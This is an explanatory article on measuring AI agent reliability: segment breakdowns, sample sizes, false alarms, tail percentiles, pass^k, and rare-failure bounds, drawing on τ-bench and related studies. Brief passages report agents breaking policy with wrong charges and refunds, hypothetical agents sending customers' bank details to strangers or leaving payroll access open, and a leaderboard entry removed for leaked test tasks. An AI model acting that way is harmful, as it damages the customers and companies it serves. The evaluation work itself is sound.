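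Labelling errors distort small segments most. Suppose the office agent's owner uses a language model to sort tasks, and it wrongly labels 1% of calendar and email tasks as account changes. The 700 mislabelled tasks, most of which succeeded, join 1,000 real account changes and raise the segment's apparent success rate from 40% to 64%. When the segments are groups of people, the labels can also be less accurate for the smaller groups. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) examines a common method of inferring race from surname and address. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.61 and 0.77 for the two smallest groups and above 0.9 for all the others.

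### How many tasks a segment needs

To estimate a success rate p to within d on either side, with 95% confidence, the company needs about

n = p(1 − p) × (1.96 / d)²

tasks from that segment. For account changes, where p is 0.4, a margin of 5 percentage points takes 369 tasks. For refunds, where p is 0.9, it takes 139. A random sample of the agent's work would need to contain nearly 37,000 tasks to include 369 account changes, unless the company samples that segment more heavily.

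Comparing two versions takes fewer tasks when the change is large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 10%, the company needs about 30 account changes for each version. For the same chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 30%, it needs about 350 for each. A small routine check before each release would therefore probably have caught the update that caused the fall to 10%, but it would miss many smaller regressions.

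Segments shrink quickly when they combine several properties. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from hospital records. A sample of 5,000 patients contained 2,689 women, 620 women over 80, and 6 Hispanic women over 80. The researchers split the sample by sex, age and ethnicity into 32 groups, nearly half of which had fewer than 25 patients.

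Repeating the same few tasks does not make up for having too few tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) simulates 20 tasks with 100 runs each, where the success rate varies at random between 0% and 100% from task to task. For a design like this, treating the 2,000 runs as independent tasks gives a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, when the correct figure is about 6.5.

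### Why the worst segment looks worse than it is

Suppose the company splits refunds into 20 segments by language and product and checks 50 tasks in each. Even if the agent's true success rate is 90% in every segment, the measured rates will differ by chance. On average, the lowest will be about 81.5% and the highest about 97%, so a report would show a gap of more than 15 points where no difference exists. With 500 tasks per segment, the lowest would average about 87.5%.

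*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that many common measures of the gap between groups are biased upward. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, does not remove this bias, because the intervals surround a figure that is already too high. People often respond by dropping small groups, but that can exclude the people the breakdown was supposed to protect.

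The observed variance between segments includes both real differences and sampling noise. To correct for the noise, the evaluator subtracts the average squared standard error and treats a negative result as zero. *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) traces this method to work by Cochran in 1954. With 50 refunds per segment, the standard error is 4.2 points and its square is 18. If the 20 measured rates have a standard deviation of 6 points, their variance is 36. Subtracting 18 leaves 18, so the true rates have a standard deviation of about 4.2 points.

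The company can also use new tasks to retest the segment that appears worst. If its poor result was luck, its new rate will probably be close to the other segments' rates.

Testing many segments separately produces false alarms. If no segment has changed and the company tests 20 of them independently at the usual 5% level, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so the company tests each segment at the 0.25% level. With 50 tasks, a refund segment would then have to score about 13 points below 90% to raise an alarm, instead of about 8.

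The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It ranks the 20 p-values (the probability of a result at least this extreme if nothing has changed) from smallest to largest. It finds the last p-value that is no greater than 5% times its rank divided by 20, then flags that segment and all those ranked before it. This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged segments to 5%. The method suits a company that will recheck each flagged segment, while Bonferroni is better if a single alarm would stop a release.

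These corrections fail if the basic test is wrong. Ren and Ahn randomly split SharpInsight's users into two halves 4,000 times and compared the halves on seven measures. Both halves used the same agent, so any difference a test flagged was a false alarm. A test that treated each request as independent raised at least one false alarm in 98% of the splits. The main problem was that requests from one person resemble each other, and a few heavy users can shift a rate. Multiple comparisons cannot be the main cause, because seven independent tests at the same threshold should raise a false alarm only about 28% of the time.

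When Ren and Ahn grouped requests by user and calibrated the thresholds on half of the splits, the false-alarm rate on the other half fell to 4.5%, but the test became less sensitive. The failure rate would have to rise by 3.2 points, from its normal 3.6% to 6.8%, before the test had an 80% chance of detecting the change. For long reports, it would have to rise by 9.7 points. A company with about a thousand users can therefore detect large regressions in a segment, but the absence of an alarm doesn't prove that nothing has got worse.

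### Borrowing strength from other segments

Partial pooling reduces noise by moving each segment's measured rate towards the average of all segments. Small segments move further because their own data are less reliable. One of the formulas that Herlihy and colleagues test can be written as

estimate = average + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (measured rate − average)

where τ² is the variance of the true rates between segments and σ² is the squared standard error of this segment's rate. In the refund example both are about 18, so the estimate lies halfway between the measured rate and the average. A segment that scored 80%, where the average is 90%, gets an estimate of 85%. If the company had checked 500 tasks in that segment, σ² would be about 1.8 and the estimate would be 80.9%.

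Herlihy and colleagues tested several such methods on records of 73,988 hospital admissions, comparing estimates from samples of 5,000 with the rates in the full data. Three pooling methods were substantially more accurate than separate estimates for each group, with the largest gains in groups of 25 patients or fewer. Their own method uses regression to share information between groups that have a trait in common, such as age band. It produced confidence intervals up to 20% narrower than the standard ones that still contained the true rate about as often as they should.

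*Model-based metrics* (2021) reports that its pooling method gives much narrower intervals for small groups and often more accurate estimates, but in Herlihy and colleagues' tests the method's intervals missed the true rate too often. The method also makes the estimates for different groups depend on one another, so an error in one can carry over to the rest.

For agents, the greater danger is pooling segments that have little in common. Suppose the company has checked only 20 account changes, with a success rate of 40%, and pools them with the refund segments. σ² is now 120, and the formula estimates the success rate for account changes at about 83.5%, which makes the agent's worst failure look only mildly disappointing. It is reasonable to pool refunds in Spanish with refunds in French, because the agent does much the same work in both, but not to pool refunds with permission changes. A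 report that uses pooled rates should print the raw rates and the number of tasks beside them.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), which fits a related model to nine agent benchmarks, likewise notes that the model can estimate comparisons with little data but cannot make up for the missing evidence. Too little data also makes intervals wide. In the hospital data, Herlihy and colleagues found no detectable difference between groups in how often the system missed high-risk patients. They explicitly did not take this as evidence that the system treated the groups equally, because the samples were too small to settle the question.

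### Differences with innocent causes, and hidden differences

A real difference between segments can come from the mix of tasks in each, even if the agent treats the segments the same. Suppose it succeeds at 95% of simple refunds and 75% of disputed ones. If a quarter of refunds are disputed, the overall success rate is 90%. If half of the refunds requested in Spanish are disputed, the rate for Spanish is 85%, even though the agent handles each kind of refund equally well in every language.

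Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that this problem is general. Even the best possible predictive model usually scores differently across groups when the groups' data differ. They propose weighting the whole population to match one group's mix, then comparing the weighted score with that group's score. In the refund example, the company would calculate the success rate for all refunds as if half were disputed. The result is 85%, the same as for Spanish, so the share of disputed refunds explains the whole gap.

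They tried the method on models that predicted people's income and health coverage from US census data. The recorded characteristics explained much of the difference in performance between racial and ethnic groups when the models predicted whether someone earned over $50,000, but generally did not when the models predicted whether someone had public health insurance.

Even when the mix of requests explains a gap, the agent can still be at fault. It may handle disputed refunds badly because its developers tested it mainly on simple ones, and this affects Spanish speakers more. Pfohl and colleagues warn that their weighted comparison can't distinguish this kind of poor performance from differences that would remain with the best possible model. The company should therefore also publish the unadjusted rate of 85%, because that is what Spanish-speaking customers experience.

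Users who give up on the agent can distort a breakdown as well as the overall rate. If Spanish speakers with disputed refunds phone instead, the agent's measured success rate in Spanish rises to 95%. Pfohl and colleagues find that a plain breakdown and their weighted comparison can each be trusted here only with an assumption about how cases entered the data. The company would have to check its phone records to find the problem.

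Their analysis concerns models that predict a yes-or-no outcome, and an agent can fail in many more ways. But its arithmetic for unequal mixes and missing cases applies to any success rate.

### Segments that nobody thought to define

A breakdown can reveal only the segments it includes. In March and April 2026, three changes to the coding agent Claude Code made it perform worse. Anthropic found that each had affected "a different slice of traffic" on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. The company had trouble distinguishing early complaints from normal variation in feedback, and neither its internal use nor its tests reproduced the faults at first. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that users reported very different symptoms depending on when they worked and which features they used.

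The software developer Willison (2026) highlighted a bug that affected only sessions left idle for more than an hour. On March 26, Anthropic began clearing the agent's older reasoning from these sessions so that they would resume faster. The software should have done this once per session, but the bug repeated it at every turn, making the agent forgetful and repetitive until Anthropic fixed it on April 10. Few people would think of treating "sessions resumed after an hour" as a segment before such a bug appeared, and a test suite that runs each task from start to finish without a break contains no such sessions.

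Automatic search can find such segments. The most striking results come from image and text classifiers rather than agents. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started from the well-known pattern that models with higher accuracy on data like their training data also tend to have higher accuracy on data from elsewhere. They trained 1,800 models to detect abnormalities in chest X-rays from several sources and tested them on images from another hospital system. The correlation between accuracy on images like the training data and accuracy on the other hospital system's images was 0.86, out of a maximum of 1.

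The researchers then built a search method called OODSelect, which looks for a subset of images, of a chosen size, in which the correlation is as low as possible. It starts from a table of which models classified which images correctly, gives each image a weight between 0 and 1, and adjusts the weights step by step. Among 71,433 X-rays, it found 55,000 for which the correlation was −0.60. This means that on more than three-quarters of the new images, the models that did better on data like their training data tended to do worse. A hospital that chose the model with the best average would have chosen badly for most of these patients.

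Searching for subsets of images with a negative correlation may turn some up by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues used one set of models for the search and another for the test. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. Subsets of the most frequently misclassified images had correlations near zero, so the negative correlations were not simply due to hard or mislabelled images. The effect varied between datasets. In a collection of photographs, drawings and sketches, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation contained only 6% of the images.

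This is good evidence that an average can conceal a reversal in a large part of the data. There is weaker evidence that anyone can use the discovered subsets. The researchers tested new models on the same images that the search had selected, so the pattern may not hold for new patients of the same kind. The selected patients are also hard to describe. One group of lung-lining conditions appeared in 68% of the selected X-rays and 61% of the full set, a real difference but too small to identify the affected patients. When the researchers asked AI models to describe the subsets in other datasets, the descriptions were unreliable.

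Salaudeen and colleagues found no such reversal in vision-language models, which interpret images and text together and had not been trained specifically for these tasks. They caution that this doesn't prove those models robust, since the models may have been familiar with all of the images or none of them. In the conference version of the paper, they also softened an earlier claim that the positive correlation "is often" a product of aggregation, writing instead that it "can be".

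OODSelect needs results from hundreds or thousands of models, but an agent developer may have only a handful of versions, so a simpler search through recorded properties is more practical. Suppose the office agent's logs record 20 yes-or-no properties of each task, such as whether it has an attachment or involves a new customer. These define 40 segments based on one property and 760 based on two. If the company tests all 800 at the 5% level, it should expect about 40 false alarms even if the agent works equally well everywhere. To guard against these, it should search one half of its data and check the findings on the other half, keeping all of each user's tasks in the same half.

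Such a search can combine only the facts in the logs. If nobody records how long a session was idle, the search can't find a fault that appears after an hour of idleness. People who read a random sample of failed runs may notice a shared circumstance that the logs omit, and the company can then start recording it.

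## Tail percentiles and other measures of the worst cases

A company can examine an agent's worst results without first choosing segments. It sorts the results from best to worst and reports on the bottom of the list, known as the tail. The usual summary is a tail percentile, the value below which a stated small share of the results falls.

Tail percentiles are no use for single runs, because each run either passes or fails. The office agent fails 3.9% of its 100,000 tasks a month, so the 3rd percentile of its results is a fail and the 5th is a pass. Together they show only that the failure rate is between 3% and 5%, while the average gives the exact rate.

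Percentiles become useful when results can take many values, such as the success rates of different tasks or users, or the time or cost of each run. A report has to specify which of these it uses, because the results can differ widely for the same agent. If each task is assigned the success rate for its kind, the office agent's 5th percentile is 90%, the rate for refunds. Over the 12,000 users in the earlier example, it is 0%. Most of those users sent only one request in the month, and the agent failed that request for 1,500 users (12.5% of the total). A success rate based on one request can only be 0% or 100%, so a percentile over users is informative only for people who use the agent often.

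### Percentiles and expected shortfall

The q-th percentile is the smallest value x for which at least q% of the results are x or lower. For time and cost, high results are bad, so the 95th percentile replaces the 5th.

A percentile marks where the tail begins but not how bad it gets. Suppose two versions of the office agent both have a 95th percentile of 60 seconds per task. The slowest 5% of tasks might take 90 seconds on average with one version and 30 minutes with the other. Expected shortfall, a measure from finance, captures this difference. It is the mean result within the worst stated share of cases:

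expected shortfall = (sum of the worst m results) / m

where m is the stated share of the number of results. At 5%, the expected shortfall is 90 seconds for one version and 1,800 for the other.

A developer judged on the 95th percentile has little reason to fix the slowest tasks, because cutting one from 30 minutes to 5 leaves the percentile at 60 seconds. The same fix lowers the expected shortfall, which is the mean of the worst 5% of tasks, but a few extreme results can dominate that mean. In a sample of 1,000 tasks, the worst 5% are 50 tasks, and a single one that hangs for a day adds almost half an hour to their mean. Reporting both numbers takes little effort and avoids most of these problems. If a failure is so rare that the sample may not contain one, neither number helps, and the company has to estimate the rate of that failure directly.

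### Measures of repeated runs

pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k runs of the same task, averaged over tasks. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed it as a counterpart to pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. pass@k comes from code generation, where automatic tests can pick the working program out of several attempts, so one success is enough. A customer-service agent usually has nothing to pick out the right attempt, and it should handle the same request correctly for every customer who makes it.

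If p is the agent's true success rate on a task, then

pass^k = average of pᵏ over all tasks

pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ over all tasks

With k = 1, both equal the ordinary success rate. As k grows, pass^k falls or stays level, while pass@k rises or stays level. The names differ by one character, so stating clearly which one a score is helps prevent confusion.

Since nobody knows p, the evaluator runs each task n times and counts c successes. Raising c/n to the power k gives an estimate that is too high on average. Yao and colleagues instead use the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded:

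estimate of pass^k for one task = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Suppose the agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs. There are 56 possible groups of three runs, and 20 of them contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 35.7%. Cubing 6/8 would give 42.2%. The matching estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), which is 100% here because, with only two failures, every group of three includes a success. The formulas need at least k runs per task, so nobody can calculate pass^5 from a test that ran each task once.

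Rabanser and colleagues measure repeatability in a different way:

outcome consistency = average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which is largest (0.25) when p is 50%. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)². Outcome consistency is 0 if the agent succeeds half the time on each task, and 1 if each task always gives the same result. An agent that fails every task also scores 1, so the measure means little without the success rate.

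### Two agents with the same average

Suppose the company wants the office agent to take on 100 recurring reports, each due on all five working days of the week. The company tests two versions of the agent. Version A has an 80% chance of getting each report right on any given day. Version B always gets the same 80 reports right and the other 20 wrong.

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
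| pass^5 | 33% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 99.97% | 80% |
| 10th percentile of success rates over reports | 80% | 0% |
| Expected shortfall, worst 10% of reports | 80% | 0% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.36 | 1 |

Pass^5 and the 10th percentile both measure bad cases, but they rank the two versions in opposite orders. B scores much higher on pass^5, because A's score is only 0.8⁵, or 0.33, which means A is likely to spoil two reports in three at least once a week. A scores much higher on the 10th percentile because all its reports fail equally often.

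A team that sends reports out unread should use pass^5 and choose B, after giving the 20 reports that B fails back to staff. A service desk that has to produce something for every department should use the 10th percentile and choose A, provided that somebody checks the output. Under B, a department whose report is among the 20 never gets a correct report. If the check is automatic and reruns are cheap, the desk should use pass@5, and A will nearly always produce a correct report within five attempts.

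The choice of percentile can also change which agent ranks higher. B's 10th percentile is 0%, but its 25th is 100%, which puts it ahead of A. Expected shortfall changes more gradually with the cutoff. For the worst 25% of reports, it is still 80% for A and is 20% for B, because B succeeds on a fifth of those reports.

For any agent that averages 80%, pass^5 must lie between A's 33% and B's 80%, and it is higher the more the failures are concentrated in the same tasks. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts customer-service tests to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by pass@1 to separate consistency from ability. Over five runs, the equivalent ratio of pass^5 to pass@1 would be 0.41 for A and 1 for B. As with outcome consistency, a weak agent can score well on this ratio. An agent that always completes the same tenth of the tasks and never any others also scores 1.

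Rankings by pass^5 and pass@1 differ on real tests too. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark* tests agents on the spreadsheet and document questions that a business analyst might face. GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest pass^5, at 62.5%, but the smaller model Inkling 2 Small has the highest pass@1, at 71.3%. Since pass^5 can never exceed pass@1, Astra's pass@1 is at most 8.8 percentage points below Inkling's. A company that runs the same analysis every week would therefore have good reason to prefer Astra.

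### Why a few runs make the tail look worse

A's true success rate is 80% on every report, but the company has to measure it. With five runs per report, chance alone produces the following results:

| Successes in five runs | Share of A's reports |
|---|---|
| 5 | 32.8% |
| 4 | 41.0% |
| 3 | 20.5% |
| 2 or fewer | 5.8% |

The lowest 5.8% of reports score 40% or less, and the next 20.5% score 60%. The measured 10th percentile is therefore 60%, although no report has a true rate below 80%. Adding more reports would not help, because the shares in the table would stay the same. Running each report more times would reduce the gap, but only slowly. With 50 runs each, the measured 10th percentile is still only 72%. B does not have this problem because its results never vary.

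This is the same artefact that makes the worst of 20 equal segments look bad. The correction also starts by removing the variance from sampling noise. Suppose a version C also averages 80%, but the share of its reports with a true success rate below x is x⁴. Its true 10th percentile is 56%, because 0.56⁴ is about 0.1. With five runs per report, the measured 10th percentile is 40%.

C's measured rates have a variance of about 0.053. The company can estimate the noise in each rate as r(1 − r)/(n − 1), where r is the measured rate and n the number of runs. On average this accounts for half of the variance, and the other half, about 0.027, is the variance of the true rates. The company then fits a distribution with that variance and an average of 80%, and reads off its 10th percentile. A beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, gives 56%.

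For A, the subtraction leaves nothing, so the corrected 10th percentile is 80%. Fitting the curve is the weakest step because it requires assuming a shape. If a few reports are impossible for the agent and the rest are easy, a smooth curve can give the wrong percentile.

Partial pooling moves each measured rate towards the average. This improves the estimates for individual reports but leaves them less spread out than the true rates, so it doesn't solve the problem by itself. For C, the 10th percentile of the pooled estimates would be 60%, which is slightly too high.

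Retesting requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The company picks the worst tenth of reports from the original runs and runs the agent on them five more times. The table shows the expected average results for a large number of reports.

| Mean success rate of the worst tenth of reports | A | C |
|---|---|---|
| In the runs used to pick them | 47% | 30% |
| In five new runs of the same reports | 80% | 55% |
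| True expected shortfall | 80% | 45% |

The original runs make the tail look worse than it is, because the company selected those reports partly for their bad luck in those runs. The new runs remove that bias, but for C they make the tail look better than it is, because some of the truly worst reports had lucky first runs and were not selected. On average, the true value lies between the two figures, so a company that publishes both gives an honest range.

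Having only a few runs per task also inflates outcome consistency. With five runs per task, the formula applied to measured rates gives, on average, 0.2 plus 0.8 times the true value. Agent A would score 0.49 instead of 0.36, and an agent that succeeds at every task half the time would score 0.2 instead of 0. This shrinks the differences between agents by a fifth but does not change their expected ranking. Multiplying each task's measured variance by n/(n − 1) before applying the formula removes the bias. The group-counting estimate of pass^k has no such bias, which is a good reason to prefer it when runs are expensive.

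### Intervals for a percentile

A confidence interval for a percentile needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution if a single run measures the quantity exactly, as it does for time or cost. Each result has a 10% chance of falling below the true 10th percentile. In a random sample of 100 tasks, the number below it will be between 5 and 16 about 95.6% of the time, so the interval runs from the 5th-lowest result to the 17th-lowest. It is often lopsided, and much wider than the interval for an average.

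A small sample may contain no tasks from the tail. A sample of 20 tasks has a 36% chance of including none from the worst 5%. A sample needs 59 tasks to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

The same method can mislead when the results are success rates measured over a few runs. If the company tested A on thousands of reports with five runs each, the interval would narrow around 60%, the 10th percentile of the measured rates. This differs from the 10th percentile of the true rates, which is what the company is trying to estimate.

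Intervals for pass^k are simpler because pass^k is an average over tasks. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the per-task estimates divided by the square root of the number of tasks. For expected shortfall, the company can bootstrap by resampling whole tasks, keeping each task's runs together, but this doesn't remove the bias from having few runs.

### Two studies that report percentiles

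Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a percentile in the pass mark for *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*. They asked coding agents to write software for seven stages of research on fruit flies, from tracking flies in video to testing whether stimulating certain nerve cells changed how the flies walked. For most stages, they compared the agent's output on each recorded experiment with a standard based on scientists' work, and expressed the result as a ratio in which 1 just meets the standard. A trial is green if the 5th percentile of the ratios is at least 1, which means at least 95% of experiments pass. It is yellow if only the mean reaches 1, and red if the mean is below 1.

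The difference matters most in registration, the stage that converts the flies' paths to a common coordinate system. An agent built from the Terminus-2 framework and the model GPT-5.4 had an average score of 1.89, nearly twice the pass mark, but none of its three trials was green. Part of the gap arises because the score averages several criteria, such as errors in the position of the arena's centre, while the grade uses only the worst criterion in each experiment. But two of the three trials were yellow, so even the worst criterion met the standard on average. Those trials missed green only because more than 5% of experiments failed.

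The strict grade is appropriate because a scientist who adopts the software will rely on it for experiments that nobody checks by hand. The grade also doesn't seem to depend much on exactly where the standard is set. When Horstmann and colleagues doubled the permitted error, 92% of 96 trials kept the same pass-or-fail result, and when they halved it, 88% did. But using the 5th percentile instead of the mean makes no difference for keypoint tracking and behaviour classification, because each trial in those stages produces only one ratio for the whole test set.

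*Reliable Evaluation of AI Agents for Investment Research* (Tian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares three agents (Codex, DSH and OpenClaw) on 62 financial research tasks, each scored out of 100. It reports the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of each agent's scores as well as the mean. Excluding marks for efficiency, DSH's mean was 3.19% higher than OpenClaw's. Its median was 10.29% higher, but its 25th and 75th percentiles were less than 1% higher, and its 10th percentile was lower. An investor who would act on a single report might therefore prefer OpenClaw despite its lower average.

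That reversal is weak evidence on its own. With 62 tasks, a 95% interval for the 10th percentile runs from the 2nd-lowest score to the 12th-lowest. The grading is also uncertain. Two language models judged many of the qualities independently, and Tian and colleagues sent 48.8% of the 484 paired judgements for further examination. Expert review lowered DSH's overall average by about 1.5 points, more than it lowered either other agent's, but the percentile comparison uses scores from before that review. Each agent's percentile also depends on its own worst tasks, which may differ between the two agents.

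### Reliability apart from accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues' twelve measures are the most ambitious attempt to report more than an average. They tested models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The tests were GAIA (165 general-assistant tasks, such as finding information on the web) and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They ran every task five times, then again with reworded instructions, with tool faults in a fifth of cases, and with changed data formats.

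| Heading | Measures | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome; same kinds of action; same order of actions; similar use of resources | Outcomes inconsistent in all models; kinds of action more stable than their order |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept despite tool faults, changed formats and reworded instructions | Most models coped with faults and formats; rewording still caused problems for many |
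| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate; whether it separates successes from failures; a combined score | Confidence matches success better in recent models; separation improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
| Safety | Share of tasks with no rule broken; severity of the breaches | Fewer breaches in recent models; wrong charges and refunds the most common |

The overall reliability score is the mean of consistency, robustness and predictability. Over the 24 months of model releases, it rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a task in more ways. The formula may account for some of this, since a weak model that fails the same tasks every time also counts as consistent.

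They leave safety out of the overall score because violations occur in the tail. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1% would look excellent on average. They recommend a separate, hard constraint that safety must not get worse.

This is the right decision, but it does not go far enough, because the safety score is itself an average. It equals 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations, where a low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks, but few companies would consider them equally good. Rabanser and colleagues also publish the number of violations at each severity level for τ-bench, and a buyer should look at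 those counts first.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that measuring accuracy alone is enough only when accuracy is nearly perfect, and that current models are far from that on realistic tests. They are responding to the objection that a capable enough model will also be reliable. Their argument holds for a model that succeeds 60% of the time, since its outcome consistency could be anywhere from 0.04 to 1. At 95% accuracy the lowest possible value is 0.81, so measuring consistency separately adds much less information. Average accuracy still doesn't measure how severe the failures are. Consistency is also not always desirable, and Rabanser and colleagues accept that a brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time is a poor one.

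The results cover only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and a language model judged the violations. The researchers set output randomness to zero wherever the model allowed it, so agents with more typical settings may be less consistent than those tested.

### From τ-bench to its successors

In the original τ-bench, a language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline, and the agent has to follow the company's policy and change the right records. The grader compares the final database with the one correct outcome and checks that the agent gave the customer the necessary information. Each run of a task starts with the same customer instructions and database, so differences between runs come from the random output of the agent and the simulated customer. pass^k therefore measures how the agent handles different conversations about the same problem.

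When Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4o in 2024, it completed about 61% of the retail tasks on one attempt, but its pass^8, the average chance of completing a task on all eight attempts, was only about 25%. They took this as a sign of how fragile such agents were. If every task had been equally hard for GPT-4o, pass^8 would have been about 2% (0.61⁸), so the failures must have been concentrated in particular tasks.

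Faulty tasks distort tail measures more than averages. If one task in ten has a wrong answer key, a perfect agent still averages 90%, but its 10th percentile is 0%. A later audit found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Accuracy was much higher on the corrected set, but consistency did not reliably improve, presumably because an agent that always fails an impossible task is already consistent. Leaked answers, by contrast, raise scores. In December 2025 Princeton removed the results of one agent design from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard because the agent's examples included tasks from the test.

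*τ³-Bench* (2026), a new version from Sierra, the company behind the original, corrects many of these errors and adds tests of voice conversations and of work with large document collections. Other researchers have kept pass^k while changing the tasks. *CAST* (2026) uses it on τ-bench and on τ-trait, which varies the personalities of the simulated customers and adds telecoms and telehealth. The CAR-bench competition planned to rank the teams in one of its 2026 tracks partly by pass^3. Scores with different values of k are not comparable. For example, version A of the office agent would have a pass^3 of 51% and a pass^8 of 17%.

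*Learning on the Job* (2026), a study of agents that learn from feedback in use, calls pass^k "a deliberately strict reliability measure" and interprets it differently in its own experiments. The definition assumes independent runs, and an agent's runs aren't independent if it remembers its last attempt.

τ-Banking, from *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), is the hardest of the new tests. It consists of 97 customer-service tasks and 698 bank documents. An average task requires 9.5 tool calls and information from 18.6 documents. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* reports results for the model that led at launch in March 2026 and for a later leader.

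| Model | pass^1 | pass^4 | pass^4 divided by pass^1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% | 0.55 |

The success rate rose by about half while pass^4 more than doubled, so the newer model completes more tasks and is more likely to repeat its successes. The rise in pass^4 is unlikely to be due to chance, because it was 11.3 points and the standard error of the difference is at most about 5 points with 97 tasks. However, some of the gain may come from the test set-up, because the later tests let every model choose between three ways of searching the documents and use its maximum reasoning effort.

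GPT-5.2 had the best average at launch but was not the most repeatable. The highest pass^4 that Shi and colleagues report for any combination of model and search method they tried is 13.4%, well above GPT-5.2's 9.3%. Sierra also noted that some models with lower overall scores were much more consistent across repeated trials.

More recent scores are higher, but the most prominent ones are averages. Artificial Analysis, which runs the banking test independently, ranks Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. The gap between first and third is less than one of the test's 97 tasks. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the banking test in its overall index with 657 business workflows in simulated versions of applications such as Gmail and Slack, according to an announcement that The Code archived.

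The voice benchmarks in the family also report single-attempt results first. *τ-Voice* reports pass@1 on 278 tasks, and Sierra's *τ-voice* shows the best score rising from 30% for a model from August 2025 to 67% for one from April 2026, against about 85% for the best text agents. An agent that succeeds in 67% of single calls on average could have a pass^4 anywhere from 20% to 67%, so a company that expects the same call every day would still need to ask for results from repeated runs.

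## Rare and severe failures

If the office agent emails a customer's bank details to a stranger once in 20,000 tasks, this happens about five times a month. A random sample of 3,000 tasks has an 86% chance of containing no such email, in which case neither a tail percentile nor a segment table would reveal the problem. Even when its sample contains no failures of a given kind, the company can calculate how common they might be.

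### What a clean record proves

If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent tasks all avoid the failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 3,000 tasks without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. If the sample contains one failure, the 3 becomes 4.7.

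| Upper bound to support | Tasks needed with no failures | Tasks needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 474,000 |

The office agent takes three months to handle 300,000 tasks, and somebody would have to check every one. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) point out in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that such evidence holds only while the model, tools and operating conditions stay materially the same. A company that changes its model every two months would never complete the test on a single model.

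The test is also hard to pass. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000 is twice as good as the 1-in-1,000 standard requires, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 tasks without a failure. For an 80% chance, its failure rate would have to be about 1 in 13,400.

Measuring a rare failure rate takes far more data than ruling one out. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million, a tenth of the rate, takes about 10 million runs.

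The rule of three assumes independent tasks drawn at random from the population of interest, so n is the number of tasks, not the number of runs. If the agent completes 100 tasks 30 times each without a failure, it could still fail every time on as many as 3% of all tasks.

### Severity levels and expected loss

The company can sort the office agent's 3,900 monthly failures by how much harm they do, using severity definitions it writes before looking at the results. The rates below are true long-run averages.

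| Level | Example | Failures a month | Cost of each | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: wasted time | A draft in the wrong format | 3,600 | $10 | $36,000 |
| 2: harm that staff can undo | A refund sent twice | 290 | $100 | $29,000 |
| 3: lasting harm to one person | Bank details sent to a stranger | 10 | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| 4: harm to the whole company | A thief uses payroll access that the agent left open | 0.1 | $2,000,000 | $200,000 |

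Expected loss is the earlier expected cost per task, with failures grouped by severity instead of by segment:

expected loss per task = sum over levels of (rate × cost of a failure)

The expected loss here is $285,000 a month, or $2.85 per task. Level 4 failures happen about once in a million tasks but account for 70% of that loss.

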